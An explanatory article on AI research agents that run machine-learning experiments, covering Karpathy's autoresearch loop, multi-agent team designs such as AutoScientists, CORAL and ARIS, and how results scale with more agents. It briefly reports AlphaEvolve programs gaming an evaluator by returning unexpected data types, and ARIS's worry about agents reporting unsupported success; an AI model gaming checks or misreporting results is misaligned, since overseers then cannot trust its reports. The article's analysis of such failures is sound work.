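# Teams of AI research agents and the automation of machine-learning research

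## What a research agent is and how one runs experiments

In automated machine-learning research, AI systems propose, run and judge experiments meant to improve AI systems. A research agent is a language model that uses tools to plan, code, run and interpret these experiments with little or no human help. Research agents work alone or in teams, and the largest teams, called swarms, have thousands of members.

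Machine-learning research is easier to automate than most science because its experiments run entirely on computers, so an agent that can write code can carry one out from start to finish. Unlike chemistry, the field also produces better AI, which might do the next round of research faster. This possibility is called recursive self-improvement. Judging how close current systems are to it requires looking at the details, starting with how a single agent runs a single experiment.

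### What the experiments measure

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. It processes text as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. Training starts from random parameters. The model takes in a batch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm called the optimizer then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the real next token more probable, and the process repeats many thousands of times. People choose how this process is set up, including the layout of the network (its architecture), the optimizer, the size of each batch, and the learning rate (how far each shift goes). Much research on training is a search for choices that yield better predictions from the same computing power.

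To measure whether a model is better, researchers test it on text that it never saw in training, because it can partly memorise its training text. Its average error on the unseen text is called the validation loss. The error on one token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. The error is 3 bits if the model gave that token a one-in-eight chance, and zero if the model was certain of it.

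Loss per token is a flawed measure because it depends on how the text is split into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, but there are fewer of them. Bits per byte avoids this problem by dividing the total bits for the whole text by its length in bytes. A byte is roughly one English letter, so if the 3-bit token above is four letters long, it comes to 0.75 bits per byte. A model that scores 0.99 needs, on average, about as much information as one coin toss to identify each letter.

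### From model to agent

By itself, a language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, the harness, carries out the commands in that text (open this file, change this line, start this run) and returns the results for the model to read. *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) describes this arrangement formally. A research task consists of a problem description, a dataset, starter code, and an evaluator that scores any submission. The agent works for a limited number of rounds. In each round, it sees the files, outputs and scores so far, produces some reasoning, and takes an action, which may be an edit, a command or a submission. Its result is the best score among all its submissions, so extra submissions cannot lower it.

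The word "agent" implies that the system chooses its own next step. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of the field by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), requires that the system, rather than a human, select the next action at some point in the research process. A chatbot that writes a training script for someone to run does not meet this requirement, because the person decides what to do at each step.

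### Karpathy's autoresearch

The best-known example is also about the simplest. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released a small project that lets an agent improve the training of a small language model overnight. As Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, explains, only three files matter:

- `program.md` holds instructions in ordinary English. The human writes and revises it.
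- `train.py` holds the model, the optimizer and the training procedure. The agent may change anything in it, and may change nothing else.
- `prepare.py` holds the data handling and the code that computes the score. Nobody edits it.

The agent reads the instructions, thinks of a change, edits `train.py` and starts a run. Every training run stops after exactly five minutes, and the scoring code reports validation bits per byte. The agent then follows the instructions for handling the result. The reading notes *karpathy/autoresearch* compare these instructions to a brief for a graduate student. If the score improved, the agent saves the new version and builds on it. If the score got worse, it restores the old version. If the run crashed, it tries a few repairs and gives up on the idea if they fail. The repeated cycle of proposing, running, scoring, and keeping or discarding a change is called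 the research loop.

Fixing each training run at five minutes allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. It also makes very different changes comparable, since a larger network and a faster optimizer are both tested over the same length of time. Karpathy acknowledges a drawback: the agent finds the best model that one particular machine can train in five minutes, so people with other hardware cannot compare their scores with his.

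Karpathy's first chart, which Garry's List reproduces, showed 83 experiments, of which the agent had kept 15. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in a later, longer run the agent did about 700 experiments over two days and found 20 improvements. Most sound modest. The newsletter Latent Space lists adjustments to the scaling of certain layers, regularization (measures against memorising), attention, the optimizer's constants and the initial parameter values. But the gains added up, and they carried over from the 12-layer model where the agent had found them to a 24-layer model.

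That transfer gave Karpathy a result on a public leaderboard. His project nanochat tracks how quickly eight GPUs can train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of 22 tests. nanochat's *Leaderboard* credits the agent with all the improvements behind the record of 9 March 2026, which cut the time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. The previous entry had cut it from 2.76 hours to 2.02, in a run that adopted a different training dataset after a human contributor noticed that it worked better. The public version of autoresearch could not have made that discovery, because the agent may not edit the file that handles the data.

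### One change, followed through the loop

In this invented session, the unmodified script scores about 0.991 bits per byte. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, measured that starting value for Karpathy's default settings. The later scores here are made up.

By default, the model reads 524,288 tokens before each time it updates its parameters. The agent reasons that five minutes is short and that smaller batches would leave time for more updates. It changes the line that sets this number to 262,144 and starts the run. The score is 0.986. Lower is better, and the score to compare against was 0.991, so the agent saves the change and compares the next run against 0.986.

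Next the agent deepens the network from 8 layers to 12. Each update now takes longer, so the model gets through less text within the time limit, and the score is 0.993. The agent restores the 8-layer version and keeps the new batch size. A third edit needs more memory than the GPU has. The run crashes, two attempts to fix it fail, and the agent moves on.

On a million bytes of unseen text, the accepted change saves 5,000 bits out of 991,000, about half a percent. That is a small gain, but the agent will try another hundred ideas before morning. The session also shows a weakness of the rule, which computer scientists call greedy because it keeps only changes that help at once. The agent threw out the deeper network, though it might have improved the result in an hour-long run or with a different learning rate.

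### What is new about it

According to Kahn, critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered part of automated machine learning (AutoML), which large companies had used for years. The comparison has some merit.

Hyperparameter tuning is the simplest kind of AutoML. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. A tuning program takes a list of hyperparameters, with limits for each, and tries combinations of values. Neural architecture search similarly tries different network designs within a family that a researcher has defined in advance.

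Evolutionary code search comes closer to autoresearch. The leading example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and repeatedly picks some of the better ones, has a language model write variations on them, and scores the variations. The user marks the part of the program that may evolve. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which applies the system to a problem in geometry, stresses that everything outside that part stays fixed.

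| Method | What may change | What picks the next trial | What judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Settings on a fixed list | A statistical rule | A fixed score |
| Neural architecture search | Network designs within a set family | A search algorithm | A fixed score |
| AlphaEvolve | A marked block of code | An evolutionary algorithm picks the parents; a language model writes the variation | The user's evaluator |
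| autoresearch | Anything in the training file | A language model that has seen the earlier results | A fixed score |

The last column hardly varies, because in all four rows code that the searcher may not alter decides what counts as better. A program can still score well without honest progress. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) mentions AlphaEvolve programs that got high scores by returning a type of data the evaluator did not expect. The rows differ mainly in the middle columns, and Karpathy relied on those differences when he answered his critics. He wrote that older architecture search was useless by comparison because his system is "an *actual* LLM writing arbitrary code".

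Ferreira and colleagues tested how much that freedom helps on Karpathy's own task, with 24 hours of training per method and three repetitions. Choosing among 14 settings, the best classical tuning method reached an average of 0.9768 (lower is better). An agent using a mid-sized open model reached 0.9904 with the same 14 settings, which is worse than random guessing (0.9873). When allowed to edit the whole script, the same model reached 0.9814, and Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model of early 2026, reached 0.9770. Given the spread between repetitions, Opus tied with the classical method. The 24 hours excluded the language models' own thinking time, which somewhat favors the agents. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which a classical optimizer shares its running statistics with Opus.

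So the critics had a point, at least for five-minute runs of a small model, where tuning ordinary settings can produce much of the available gain. But the agents were competitive only because they could edit code. This experiment doesn't show whether the stronger models released since then would pull ahead.

### How the field got here

Machines that run their own experiments are older than language models. Ding and colleagues begin their account with the Robot Scientist of 2004, which formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes. In machine learning, Auto-WEKA (2013) chose a learning algorithm and its settings together, and neural architecture search became popular from 2017. These systems searched a narrow range of possibilities, and a program could check their results.

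In August 2024, *The AI Scientist* (2024), from the company Sakana AI and several universities, broadened the goal by having language models produce the idea, the code, the experiments, the finished paper and a review of the paper. The language model's review replaced the fixed score used to judge earlier work, and its verdicts on 500 real conference submissions were about as accurate as those of human reviewers. The first version needed a code template written by people. A second version, in April 2025, removed that requirement, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *AI Scientist (Sakana)*, and *Nature* published the work in March 2026. By then, one of the system's papers had scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop, as *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports.

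AlphaEvolve returned to problems with a clear score and produced a commercially useful result. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system sped up a key operation in training the company's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

In 2026 the specialised machinery began to look unnecessary, because general coding agents had become good enough to do the job. Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) notes that the best score on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. Autoresearch contains no agent of its own; Karpathy tells users to open Claude or Codex, two commercial products, in the project folder. In May the company Prime Intellect took much the same approach to the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest with an optimizer track in which entrants try to reach a target loss in as few training steps as possible.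 Its agents made about 10,000 runs over two weeks. Prime Intellect reports in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) that their best result was 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry. By November, a single coding agent in *A-Train* (2026) had redesigned both the learning algorithm of a training program and the system code beneath it.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

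People who say that AI "does AI research" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

People who say that AI automates research may mean that it automates individual tasks. For example, an agent fixes a bug or writes a test that a researcher would otherwise have written. SWE-Bench measures this kind of work, which is now ordinary practice. Clark says most of the people he meets at frontier labs code entirely through AI systems.

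Automating experiments requires more, because the agent has to decide for itself what to try after each result. Autoresearch does this, but Karpathy chose the model, the score and the time limit beforehand. He also repeated the record-setting run five times before accepting it, and under nanochat's rules people judge whether an improvement is too ugly or too esoteric to adopt.

Automating research would also mean automating the decisions about which question is worth asking, whether the score is the right one, and whether the answer is true. The AI Scientist attempts every stage, but outsiders can't easily check how well such systems perform them. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Karpathy himself expects less of agents when results are hard to measure, and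 The Decoder quotes him as saying that "anything that feels softer is, like, worse."

Finally, accelerating progress means that AI improves faster than it would have without the agents. None of the other three guarantees this. Agents may do what people would have done anyway, or speed up a part of the work that wasn't limiting the overall pace. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, thinks it plausible that agents solve many textbook problems well but still can't improve the highly optimized algorithms of the leading companies. On that view, the 1% that AlphaEvolve cut from Gemini's training time may be better evidence of acceleration than the 11% on nanochat, a small project whose record was only weeks old. Conversely, agents that only automate tasks could considerably speed up a laboratory whose researchers spend most of their day writing code.

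## Ways of organising a team of research agents, and how they compare

Karpathy's agent follows a single path, so if it drops a promising idea too early, no other agent picks it up. Several agents could follow different paths and share what they learn, but they could also repeat each other's experiments, break each other's code, or settle together on a mediocre idea. The outcome depends partly on how the agents divide the work and which of the others' results each one sees.

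### What counts as a team

A team is several research agents that work on one problem at the same time and share at least some of their results, so one agent's findings can change what another does next. The agents are active in the same project at the same time, but they may still have to take turns on one GPU.

In what researchers call best-of-N, several agents work separately and a person keeps the best result. These agents don't form a team, because none can learn from another, but best-of-N is the right baseline for judging a team. If ten cooperating agents do no better than ten separate ones, any gain over a single agent came from the extra attempts.

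A system in which one agent calls helpers is harder to classify. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, proposes counting a component as an agent only if it has a private memory that lasts from one of its turns to the next. A critic that keeps running notes is therefore an agent, while one started afresh for every question is a tool. By this test the second version of The AI Scientist is a single agent, because one manager keeps the agenda and the model calls that write its code have no lasting memory. The memory can be a file, so an agent that shuts down after each turn still counts if it rereads its own notes when it restarts.

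Agents that share only a log are a team, even if they never exchange a message. For example, an agent can skip an experiment with a smaller batch if the log shows that it already failed. Engram, a system that Akhbari describes, is a relay and falls just outside the definition of a team, because its agents share results but are never active at the same time. Each agent works alone, writes a digest of what it learned, and is replaced by a new agent that reads the digest.

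Akhbari's larger aim is a common vocabulary, since "the multi-agent system did better" can mean many things. It divides a system into eight components: the agents, the operations available, which agent may perform which operation, who can message whom, what information they share, the rules for choosing the next step, the starting conditions, and the evaluator. It also separates the shape of a communication network from control over it. Agents that all report to one hub may still choose their own experiments, even though the network looks like a hierarchy. Published comparisons usually change several components at once, and Akhbari notes that they rarely vary the number of agents alone.

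### The main designs

| Design | Who chooses the experiments | How one agent's findings reach another |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and workers | A central planner | Through the planner |
| Parallel agents with merging | Each agent separately | A coordinator combines the successful changes after the runs |
| Conferring specialists | The specialists jointly | They edit the same code in turn before each run and explain their changes |
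| Self-organising groups | Groups that the agents form themselves | Through a forum and shared records |
| Executor and reviewer | The executor, in response to criticism | The reviewer reads the executor's files and returns a score and a list of changes |
| Evolving population | Each agent separately, starting from any earlier result | Through a shared store of scored attempts |

A central planner can stop two workers from doing the same job and catch a worker's mistake before others rely on it. But every message has to pass through the planner, and the team explores only the directions the planner proposes.

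In a team of an executor and a reviewer, the reviewer's job is to catch false conclusions. The pair doesn't search more widely than one agent. Yang, Li and Li (2026) argue in *ARIS* that the main danger in long automated projects is "plausible unsupported success", in which a result looks fine but the evidence for it is incomplete or misreported. In their system, one model does the work, and another scores it and lists the changes needed. The cycle ends when the score passes 6 out of 10 with no critical item outstanding, or after four rounds. By default the two models come from different families, such as Claude and GPT, because related models may miss the same errors. The executor sends the reviewer only file locations and a goal, so that the reviewer judges the work itself rather than the executor's summary of it.

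ARIS then audits experimental claims in three stages. A reviewer first checks the evaluation code for faults, such as "correct" answers that a model made up. Next, the system labels each claim as supported, partly supported or invalidated. Finally, a reviewer with no memory of the project compares the numbers in the paper with the raw files. Yang and colleagues justify mixing model families by citing earlier research on debates between models, so the pairing is more a reasonable precaution than a measured improvement. The pairing is also a borderline team, because under Akhbari's test a reviewer is a second agent if it remembers its earlier objections, but only a tool if it starts afresh each round.

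*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) extends AlphaEvolve's approach of evolving a population of programs. Each agent, rather than a fixed algorithm, chooses which earlier programs to build on. The agent also decides when to test its work and what to write down. The agents work in separate copies of the code and communicate mainly through a shared folder, which holds scored attempts, notes, and "skills" (reusable procedures and scripts). Automatic reminders prompt them to take notes, turn old notes into skills, and consider a new direction when their scores stall.

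Qu and colleagues tested CORAL on a problem from Anthropic, where the goal is to write a program that runs in as few processor cycles as possible. The best known result was 1,363 cycles. One CORAL agent reached 1,350, and four agents working together reached 1,103. However, the four agents made 596 evaluations and the single agent only 56. A more informative comparison is with the best of four separate runs, which the cooperating agents also beat on all three problems that Qu and colleagues tried.

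Agents seem to have benefited from borrowing each other's code. In the logs for the Anthropic problem, 36% of the team's attempts started from another agent's code, and 17% of these set a new record, compared with 9% of all attempts. Some of that difference is probably a selection effect, since an agent that starts from the best code available is more likely to set a record whoever wrote that code.

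### AutoScientists, step by step

*AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a self-organising team in enough detail to follow it as an algorithm. The standard team, released in May 2026, has six experimenters that run experiments and three analysts that work out which experiments are worth running. All nine use Claude Sonnet 4.6. A simple program starts them in a fixed order. Each agent reads the shared records, does one job, writes down the outcome and shuts down.

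The records include the best program so far (the champion), a log of every experiment, and a forum. Each group also has a queue of proposed experiments and a list of dead ends. A run goes like this:

1. **Form groups.** The agents start with no groups and no topics. On the forum they propose research directions, criticise each other's proposals, and vote on whether to keep talking. When a majority votes to stop, one analyst writes down the groups, their directions and their members. To avoid an argument over who does this, the job goes to the participating analyst whose name comes last in the alphabet.
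2. **Propose.** An analyst looks for settings that nobody has varied and calculates how much past changes in each direction moved the score. It favours directions with fewer than three experiments and puts off those whose average effect is smaller than random noise. It then adds two proposals to the queue, from different directions. At least one must be bold, such as a change of 10% or more in the model's size, unless the analyst explains publicly why no bold idea is available.
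3. **Run.** An experimenter claims a proposal, so that nobody else can take it, applies the change to the champion and trains the model.
4. **Judge.** The experimenter decides whether the new program should replace the champion.
5. **Record.** It posts the result, including failures, where every agent can read it.
6. **Regroup.** If recent experiments have brought no improvement, an analyst reopens the discussion. Groups can then merge, split, close or exchange members.

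In step 4, the experimenter has to allow for chance, because training the same program twice with different random numbers gives slightly different scores. If the new program beats the champion by more than two standard deviations of those scores, it becomes the champion. If it beats the champion, but not by that much, the experimenter repeats the run and accepts the program only if both runs beat the champion. Otherwise the experimenter discards the change.

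The system estimates σ from these repeats as √(Σd² / 2n), where d is the difference between the two scores in a pair and n is the number of pairs. On Karpathy's task, Gao and colleagues put σ at about 0.0007 bits per byte. If the champion's score is 0.9800, a new score of 0.9780 replaces it at once, but a score of 0.9790 needs a second run. Without this rule, one lucky score could mislead all nine agents, since they build on the champion.

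### How AutoScientists performed

Gao and colleagues compared the team with several single-agent systems, including a version of autoresearch that used the same model. In each comparison, the systems had either the same computing power or the same number of experiments.

Their broadest test was BioML-Bench, a set of 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks. A system's score on each task is the percentage of public leaderboard entries it beats. The team averaged 74.4%, and autoresearch, the best of the others, averaged 66.1%.

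Three drug-discovery tasks account for almost all of that gap. The team beat autoresearch by 50, 71 and 75 points on them, while its gains and losses on the other 21 tasks nearly cancel out. Short leaderboards also turn small differences in score into large differences in the percentage of entries beaten. One of the three tasks is to predict which molecules block hERG, an ion channel that matters for heart rhythm. The team scored 0.867 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), which beat 85.7% of the entries. In one of two repeats it scored 0.830, slightly below the 0.832 with which another system beat only 42.9%.

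On Karpathy's task, the team reached about 0.978 bits per byte after 34 experiments, and autoresearch after 65. Gao and colleagues therefore describe the team as 1.9 times faster, but this compares only one run of each system. Two more runs of the team finished at 0.9780 and 0.9795, so one of them missed the target in 64 experiments. After 50 experiments, the original team run had reached 0.9777 and autoresearch 0.9790, a gap of slightly less than 2σ. Autoresearch reached 0.9773 after 83 experiments.

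The team's advantage is clearer once the easy improvements are gone. Gao and colleagues started both systems from the team's best version, which scored 0.9777, and gave both the same list of dead ends. The team accepted 7 improvements in 93 experiments and lowered the score to 0.9730, while Autoresearch, the single agent, accepted none in 100. One of the seven only recalibrated the starting score, but the total gain is more than six times σ. The first improvement the team found was to reorder steps inside the attention layers, which the single agent never proposed.

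The best-replicated comparison comes from protein engineering, where each system had three runs with the same number of experiments. The systems had to predict how mutations change the binding of the coronavirus spike protein, and were scored on the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects, where 1 is perfect. The team averaged 0.838 and autoresearch 0.809, and the team's worst run beat autoresearch's best. In all three of its runs, the team discovered a useful way to transform the measurements before fitting them, which autoresearch's single agent never did.

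None of these comparisons controls for token use, and the team used more tokens because its agents also read, discuss and vote. The results therefore show that a team can make good use of scarce GPU time, but not whether a single agent would do as well if it spent as many tokens thinking between experiments.

Gao and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. On Karpathy's task, where lower scores are better, six isolated agents reached 0.9833, well behind the full team's 0.9777. Five of the six began by discovering that halving the batch size helps, and duplicated work used about a third of the budget. On hERG, though, isolated agents scored 0.853, the same as the full team's average over its three runs.

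There is little evidence that regrouping helps. A team that kept the full team's original groups throughout finished at 0.9794 on Karpathy's task, which is worse than the full team's best run but about the same as its worst.

### Three designs on the same task

Gao and colleagues built one design and removed parts of it. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, March 2026) instead compared three designs. All three used models from the GLM family, worked on a version of Karpathy's task scaled down to fit a consumer graphics card, and could consult a file of past successes and failures.

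- **Single agent.** It runs the autoresearch loop, with one proposal per round.
- **Parallel agents.** Three workers start from the same code and each propose a change without seeing the others' proposals. If more than one change beats the current best, a coordinator tries to merge them. The merged program must score better than the best individual change.
- **Conferring specialists.** Experts in architecture, in the optimizer and training schedule, and in efficiency and memory edit one copy of the code. Each takes two turns and passes its reasoning on. Only then does the model train. If the program crashes, an engineer agent tries to repair it.

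Each training run lasted 300 seconds in one set of experiments and 600 in another. With 300 seconds, the parallel agents made 7 improvements in 50 rounds and the specialists made 3. The single agent improved early and then levelled off. The parallel agents also had the lowest rates of failed checks and crashes. Mistakes accumulated in the specialists' shared code, where one specialist's edit could leave another's with missing imports or mismatched layer sizes.

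The two teams also made different kinds of changes. The parallel agents repeatedly shrank the same part of the network, from 4 times the model's width down to 0.75. The specialists changed several things at once, and one accepted edit altered the attention pattern, the learning-rate schedule and the size of an embedding table.

Shen and colleagues conclude that parallel agents suit simple changes under tight time limits and specialists suit complex redesigns with more time. The counts support the advice about simple changes, at least per round. The case for specialists rests mostly on the variety of their edits, since a more elaborate change isn't necessarily better.

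The budgets also favour the parallel agents. Shen and colleagues fixed the length of each training run and the number of rounds, but in 50 rounds three parallel workers can make 150 runs, while the specialists make about 50. The parallel agents' success rate, seven in 150 runs, is no better than the specialists' three in 50. A laboratory with idle GPUs might still prefer the parallel design because it could do three runs at once, but a laboratory with a single GPU has less reason to.

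Shen and colleagues report no repeat runs, so luck could explain the difference between seven improvements and three. The three AutoScientists runs on Karpathy's task had a standard deviation of 0.0010. If other designs vary as much, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.001 between two of them would require roughly 16 runs of each, by the usual formula. A single run can be enough to show that isolated agents do much worse than a good team, but not to rank two good teams.

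### Which tasks suit a team

The largest comparison of designs, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), uses tasks other than research. It tested 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, comparing a single agent with four alternatives: independent agents whose answers a program simply joins, a planner with workers, agents that all debate each other, and a hybrid of planner and debate. The independent agents are not a team in the sense used here, but they show what parallel effort achieves without cooperation. Every design had the same total number of steps, so each agent in a larger group had fewer.

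| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Best alternative (relative change) | Independent agents (relative change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Planner, +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Debate, +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Debate, +5.6% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | −70.0% |

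On a sixth benchmark, made up of command-line tasks, performance rose 1.7% with independent agents and fell 19.2% with planner-led teams. Across all the results, using several agents lowered performance by an average of 0.3%.

The extremes reflect how easily the work can be divided. In financial analysis, one agent can study a company's filings while another follows the news and a third assesses its operations, and the planner combines their findings. The Minecraft tasks require a short chain of steps, each dependent on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the materials and crafts the item. The planner-led team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. Only the third job was necessary, and the messages between agents used up steps that the team needed.

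Teams also help less when a single agent is already good. Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to all their results, in which the benefit of extra agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit reaches zero at P = 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%. Above that, adding agents tends to hurt performance.

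The 45% figure is only a rough guide. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and values within that range would move the threshold a long way in either direction. The equation explains only 37% of the variation in held-out results. It is better for choosing between designs, and correctly predicted the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations.

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents with a planner. They derived these figures from token records as estimates of extra work. When they counted failed tasks instead, they found that multi-agent systems failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

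Machine-learning research seems to combine features of the financial and the Minecraft tasks. One agent can study the optimizer while another studies the architecture. But every accepted change alters the program that later changes must improve, so the work is also sequential. If that is right, a research team should let its agents explore separately but give them all the current best program. AutoScientists and CORAL both do this.

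### The costs of working together

Shared records reduce duplicated work with little overhead. When Gao and colleagues stopped their agents from talking but kept the champion, log and dead-end lists, the team reached 0.9814 on Karpathy's task, compared with 0.9833 for isolated agents. Some duplication remained because groups tested the same ranges of values, which a forum comment would have warned them about.

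Sharing can also make agents agree too soon. If they all read about the same early success, they may all try to extend it, and large communities of agents do crowd around an early leader. This can happen even when agents don't talk to each other. Shen's parallel workers proposed changes separately, but they used the same model and read the same file of past results, and they kept returning to the same setting.

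Designers try to keep agents' work varied in different ways. AutoScientists requires proposals from different directions. CORAL prompts agents to reconsider when progress stalls. The Automated Alignment Researcher, a team of nine Claude agents that Akhbari also describes, gives each agent a different, deliberately vague line of research at the start. None of these methods guarantees variety. On the Anthropic problem, the strategies of two CORAL agents overlapped by 0.43 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical.

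Giving each agent its own copy of the code prevents conflicting edits, but conflicts between ideas are harder to resolve. For example, a smaller batch and a smaller network both allow more updates in five minutes. Either might help alone, but the two together might make results worse, and the team needs another training run to find out. AutoScientists mostly avoids a separate merging step by testing each change on the best program so far, though an idea may then fail only because another was adopted first. When its agents worked in isolation, they ended up with incompatible programs, and the team could not combine their gains.

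Communication also takes tokens. If every agent talks to every other, n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four agents, 36 for nine, and 4,950 for a hundred. With a planner or a forum, each agent needs only one connection, but agents still have to read the messages. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the overhead relative to a single agent was 285% for planner-led teams, 263% for debating teams, 515% for hybrids, and 58% even for independent agents.

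Dividing the work among more agents can reduce the load on each one, up to a point. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents, although total token use kept rising as the teams grew.

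## How results grow as more agents are added

Ten research agents use more tokens than one, and often more GPUs. In return, a team might finish the same work sooner, try more ideas in the same time, or solve a problem that one agent would never solve, however long it ran. There is plenty of evidence for the first benefit and very little for the last.

### Speed, coverage and ability

The most straightforward gain from adding agents is speed. The computer scientist Andrew Ng explains in *Agents Running in Parallel Get There Faster* that models give better answers when they work for longer, but then people have to wait. Agents working in parallel can do the extra work without extending the wait. One of Ng's examples is a research assistant that reads many web pages at once, which works because reading one page doesn't depend on what the others contain.

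Covering more ideas matters most when each discovery is useful on its own. Anthropic had a team of agents look for security flaws. The agents reviewed each other's reports, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. The team kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate over a long run, and one version of the team found 266. Returns are rarely better than that, but the task is unusual because the 200th flaw is still worth fixing, whereas in a search for the best way to train a model, the second-best recipe is of little use.

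To show that a team can solve problems one agent can't, researchers have to give the single agent a generous budget and find that it still fails. Epoch AI gives a plausible reason why it might in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, arguing that one model can't make good use of unlimited tokens because it has to hold them all in a single context, the text it can take into account at once. Several agents with shorter contexts can use more tokens, and Anthropic's multi-agent research tool uses 3.75 times as many as a single agent. But a single agent can also save notes and continue in a fresh context, so a fair test should let it do so.

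Tillman (2026) draws a related distinction in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*. Extra computing power may improve a model's answers only up to the largest amount the model used per task in training, or it may raise performance beyond anything seen in training. Tillman thinks the second kind is more recent and that better ways of scaling teams are likely to strengthen it.

### The parallel exponent

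The philosopher Toby Ord gave a simple account of the trade between agents and tokens in *Swarm Scaling* (2026). As Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475*, Ord sees a swarm as one more way to spend extra computing power on a problem. If N agents spend T tokens each, performance depends on

N^λ × T

where λ is the parallel exponent. If λ is 1, ten agents are as good as one agent with ten times the tokens. If λ is 0, the other nine add nothing.

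In Ord's data, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total to match one agent, so each used about half as many as the single agent. If n agents count as n^λ, then 4^λ × ½ = 1, so 4^λ = 2 and λ = 0.5. Ten agents then count as 10^0.5, or about three. Ord's own range for ten agents is 3 to 5, which corresponds to a λ between about 0.5 and 0.7.

| Agents | Count as (λ = 0.5) | Count as (λ = 0.7) | Total tokens to match one agent (λ = 0.5) | Total tokens to match one agent (λ = 0.7) |
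|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.6 | 2x | 1.5x |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5 | 3.2x | 2x |
| 100 | 10 | 25 | 10x | 4x |
| 10,000 | 100 | 631 | 100x | 16x |

The "count as" columns also show the maximum speedup. Four agents that each need half the tokens can finish in half the time if they all run at the same time and never wait for each other.

When the total budget is fixed, however, adding agents reduces performance if λ is below 1. Suppose a laboratory has 100 million tokens and λ is 0.5. One agent can use them all. Four agents get 25 million each and perform like one agent with 2 × 25 = 50 million. A hundred agents get one million each and perform like one agent with 10 million. In general, N agents sharing B tokens perform like one agent with B × N^(λ−1) tokens. On this account, the main reason to use a swarm is to save time, although it needs more tokens to achieve the same result.

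"Ten agents count as three" means that ten agents do as well as one agent with three times the tokens, which may be only slightly better than one agent with the original amount. If a test score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, ten agents with λ = 0.5 score 5 points higher than one. If the score has stopped rising with tokens, adding agents won't raise it, whatever the value of λ.

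The formula also becomes less reliable as teams grow. "About twice as many tokens" could mean 1.7 times or 2.3 times, which would put λ at 0.62 or 0.40. The difference is modest for ten agents, but 10,000 agents would count as about 290 with the higher λ and about 40 with the lower.

A comparison at four agents can't show that the curve is a power law at all. The blog post *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* applies a formula that the computer scientist Neil Gunther developed for adding processors to a machine:

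C(N) = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

Here C(N) is how many workers the N workers count as, σ reflects work that they can't do in parallel, and κ reflects the effort of keeping every pair up to date with each other. Suppose again that four agents count as two. If κ is zero, then σ must be one third, ten agents count as 2.5, and no team counts as more than three. If σ is 0.2, then κ must be about 0.033, the best team has five agents, and ten agents count as only 1.7. All three curves give the same value for four agents, but for 10,000 agents they range from a hundredfold gain to a result worse than one agent's.

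Clark notes that economists have long used an exponent like λ for human researchers, under the name "stepping on toes". In growth models of automated research, a higher λ makes an intelligence explosion more likely. Ord had hoped to find a lower value.

### Research as a graph of steps

Ord's formula doesn't explain why extra agents lose value. One cause is that research has to be done in order, since nobody can improve a training recipe before someone has found it. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates this with a graph of experiments, each of which can start only when the earlier experiments it builds on are complete.

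The graph starts from a baseline recipe with a value of zero and grows in layers. A typical graph has about 723 steps in 17 layers. Each new step is a variant of a parent in the layer above, and parents that improved more on their own predecessors get more variants. Nearly half of the steps also merge ideas from other branches. A step's value is that of its best parent plus a random change. Near the start, about five in six variants beat their parent, but in the deepest layer only about one in three does. Deeper steps also take longer, with the time per step rising from 1 unit to 10.

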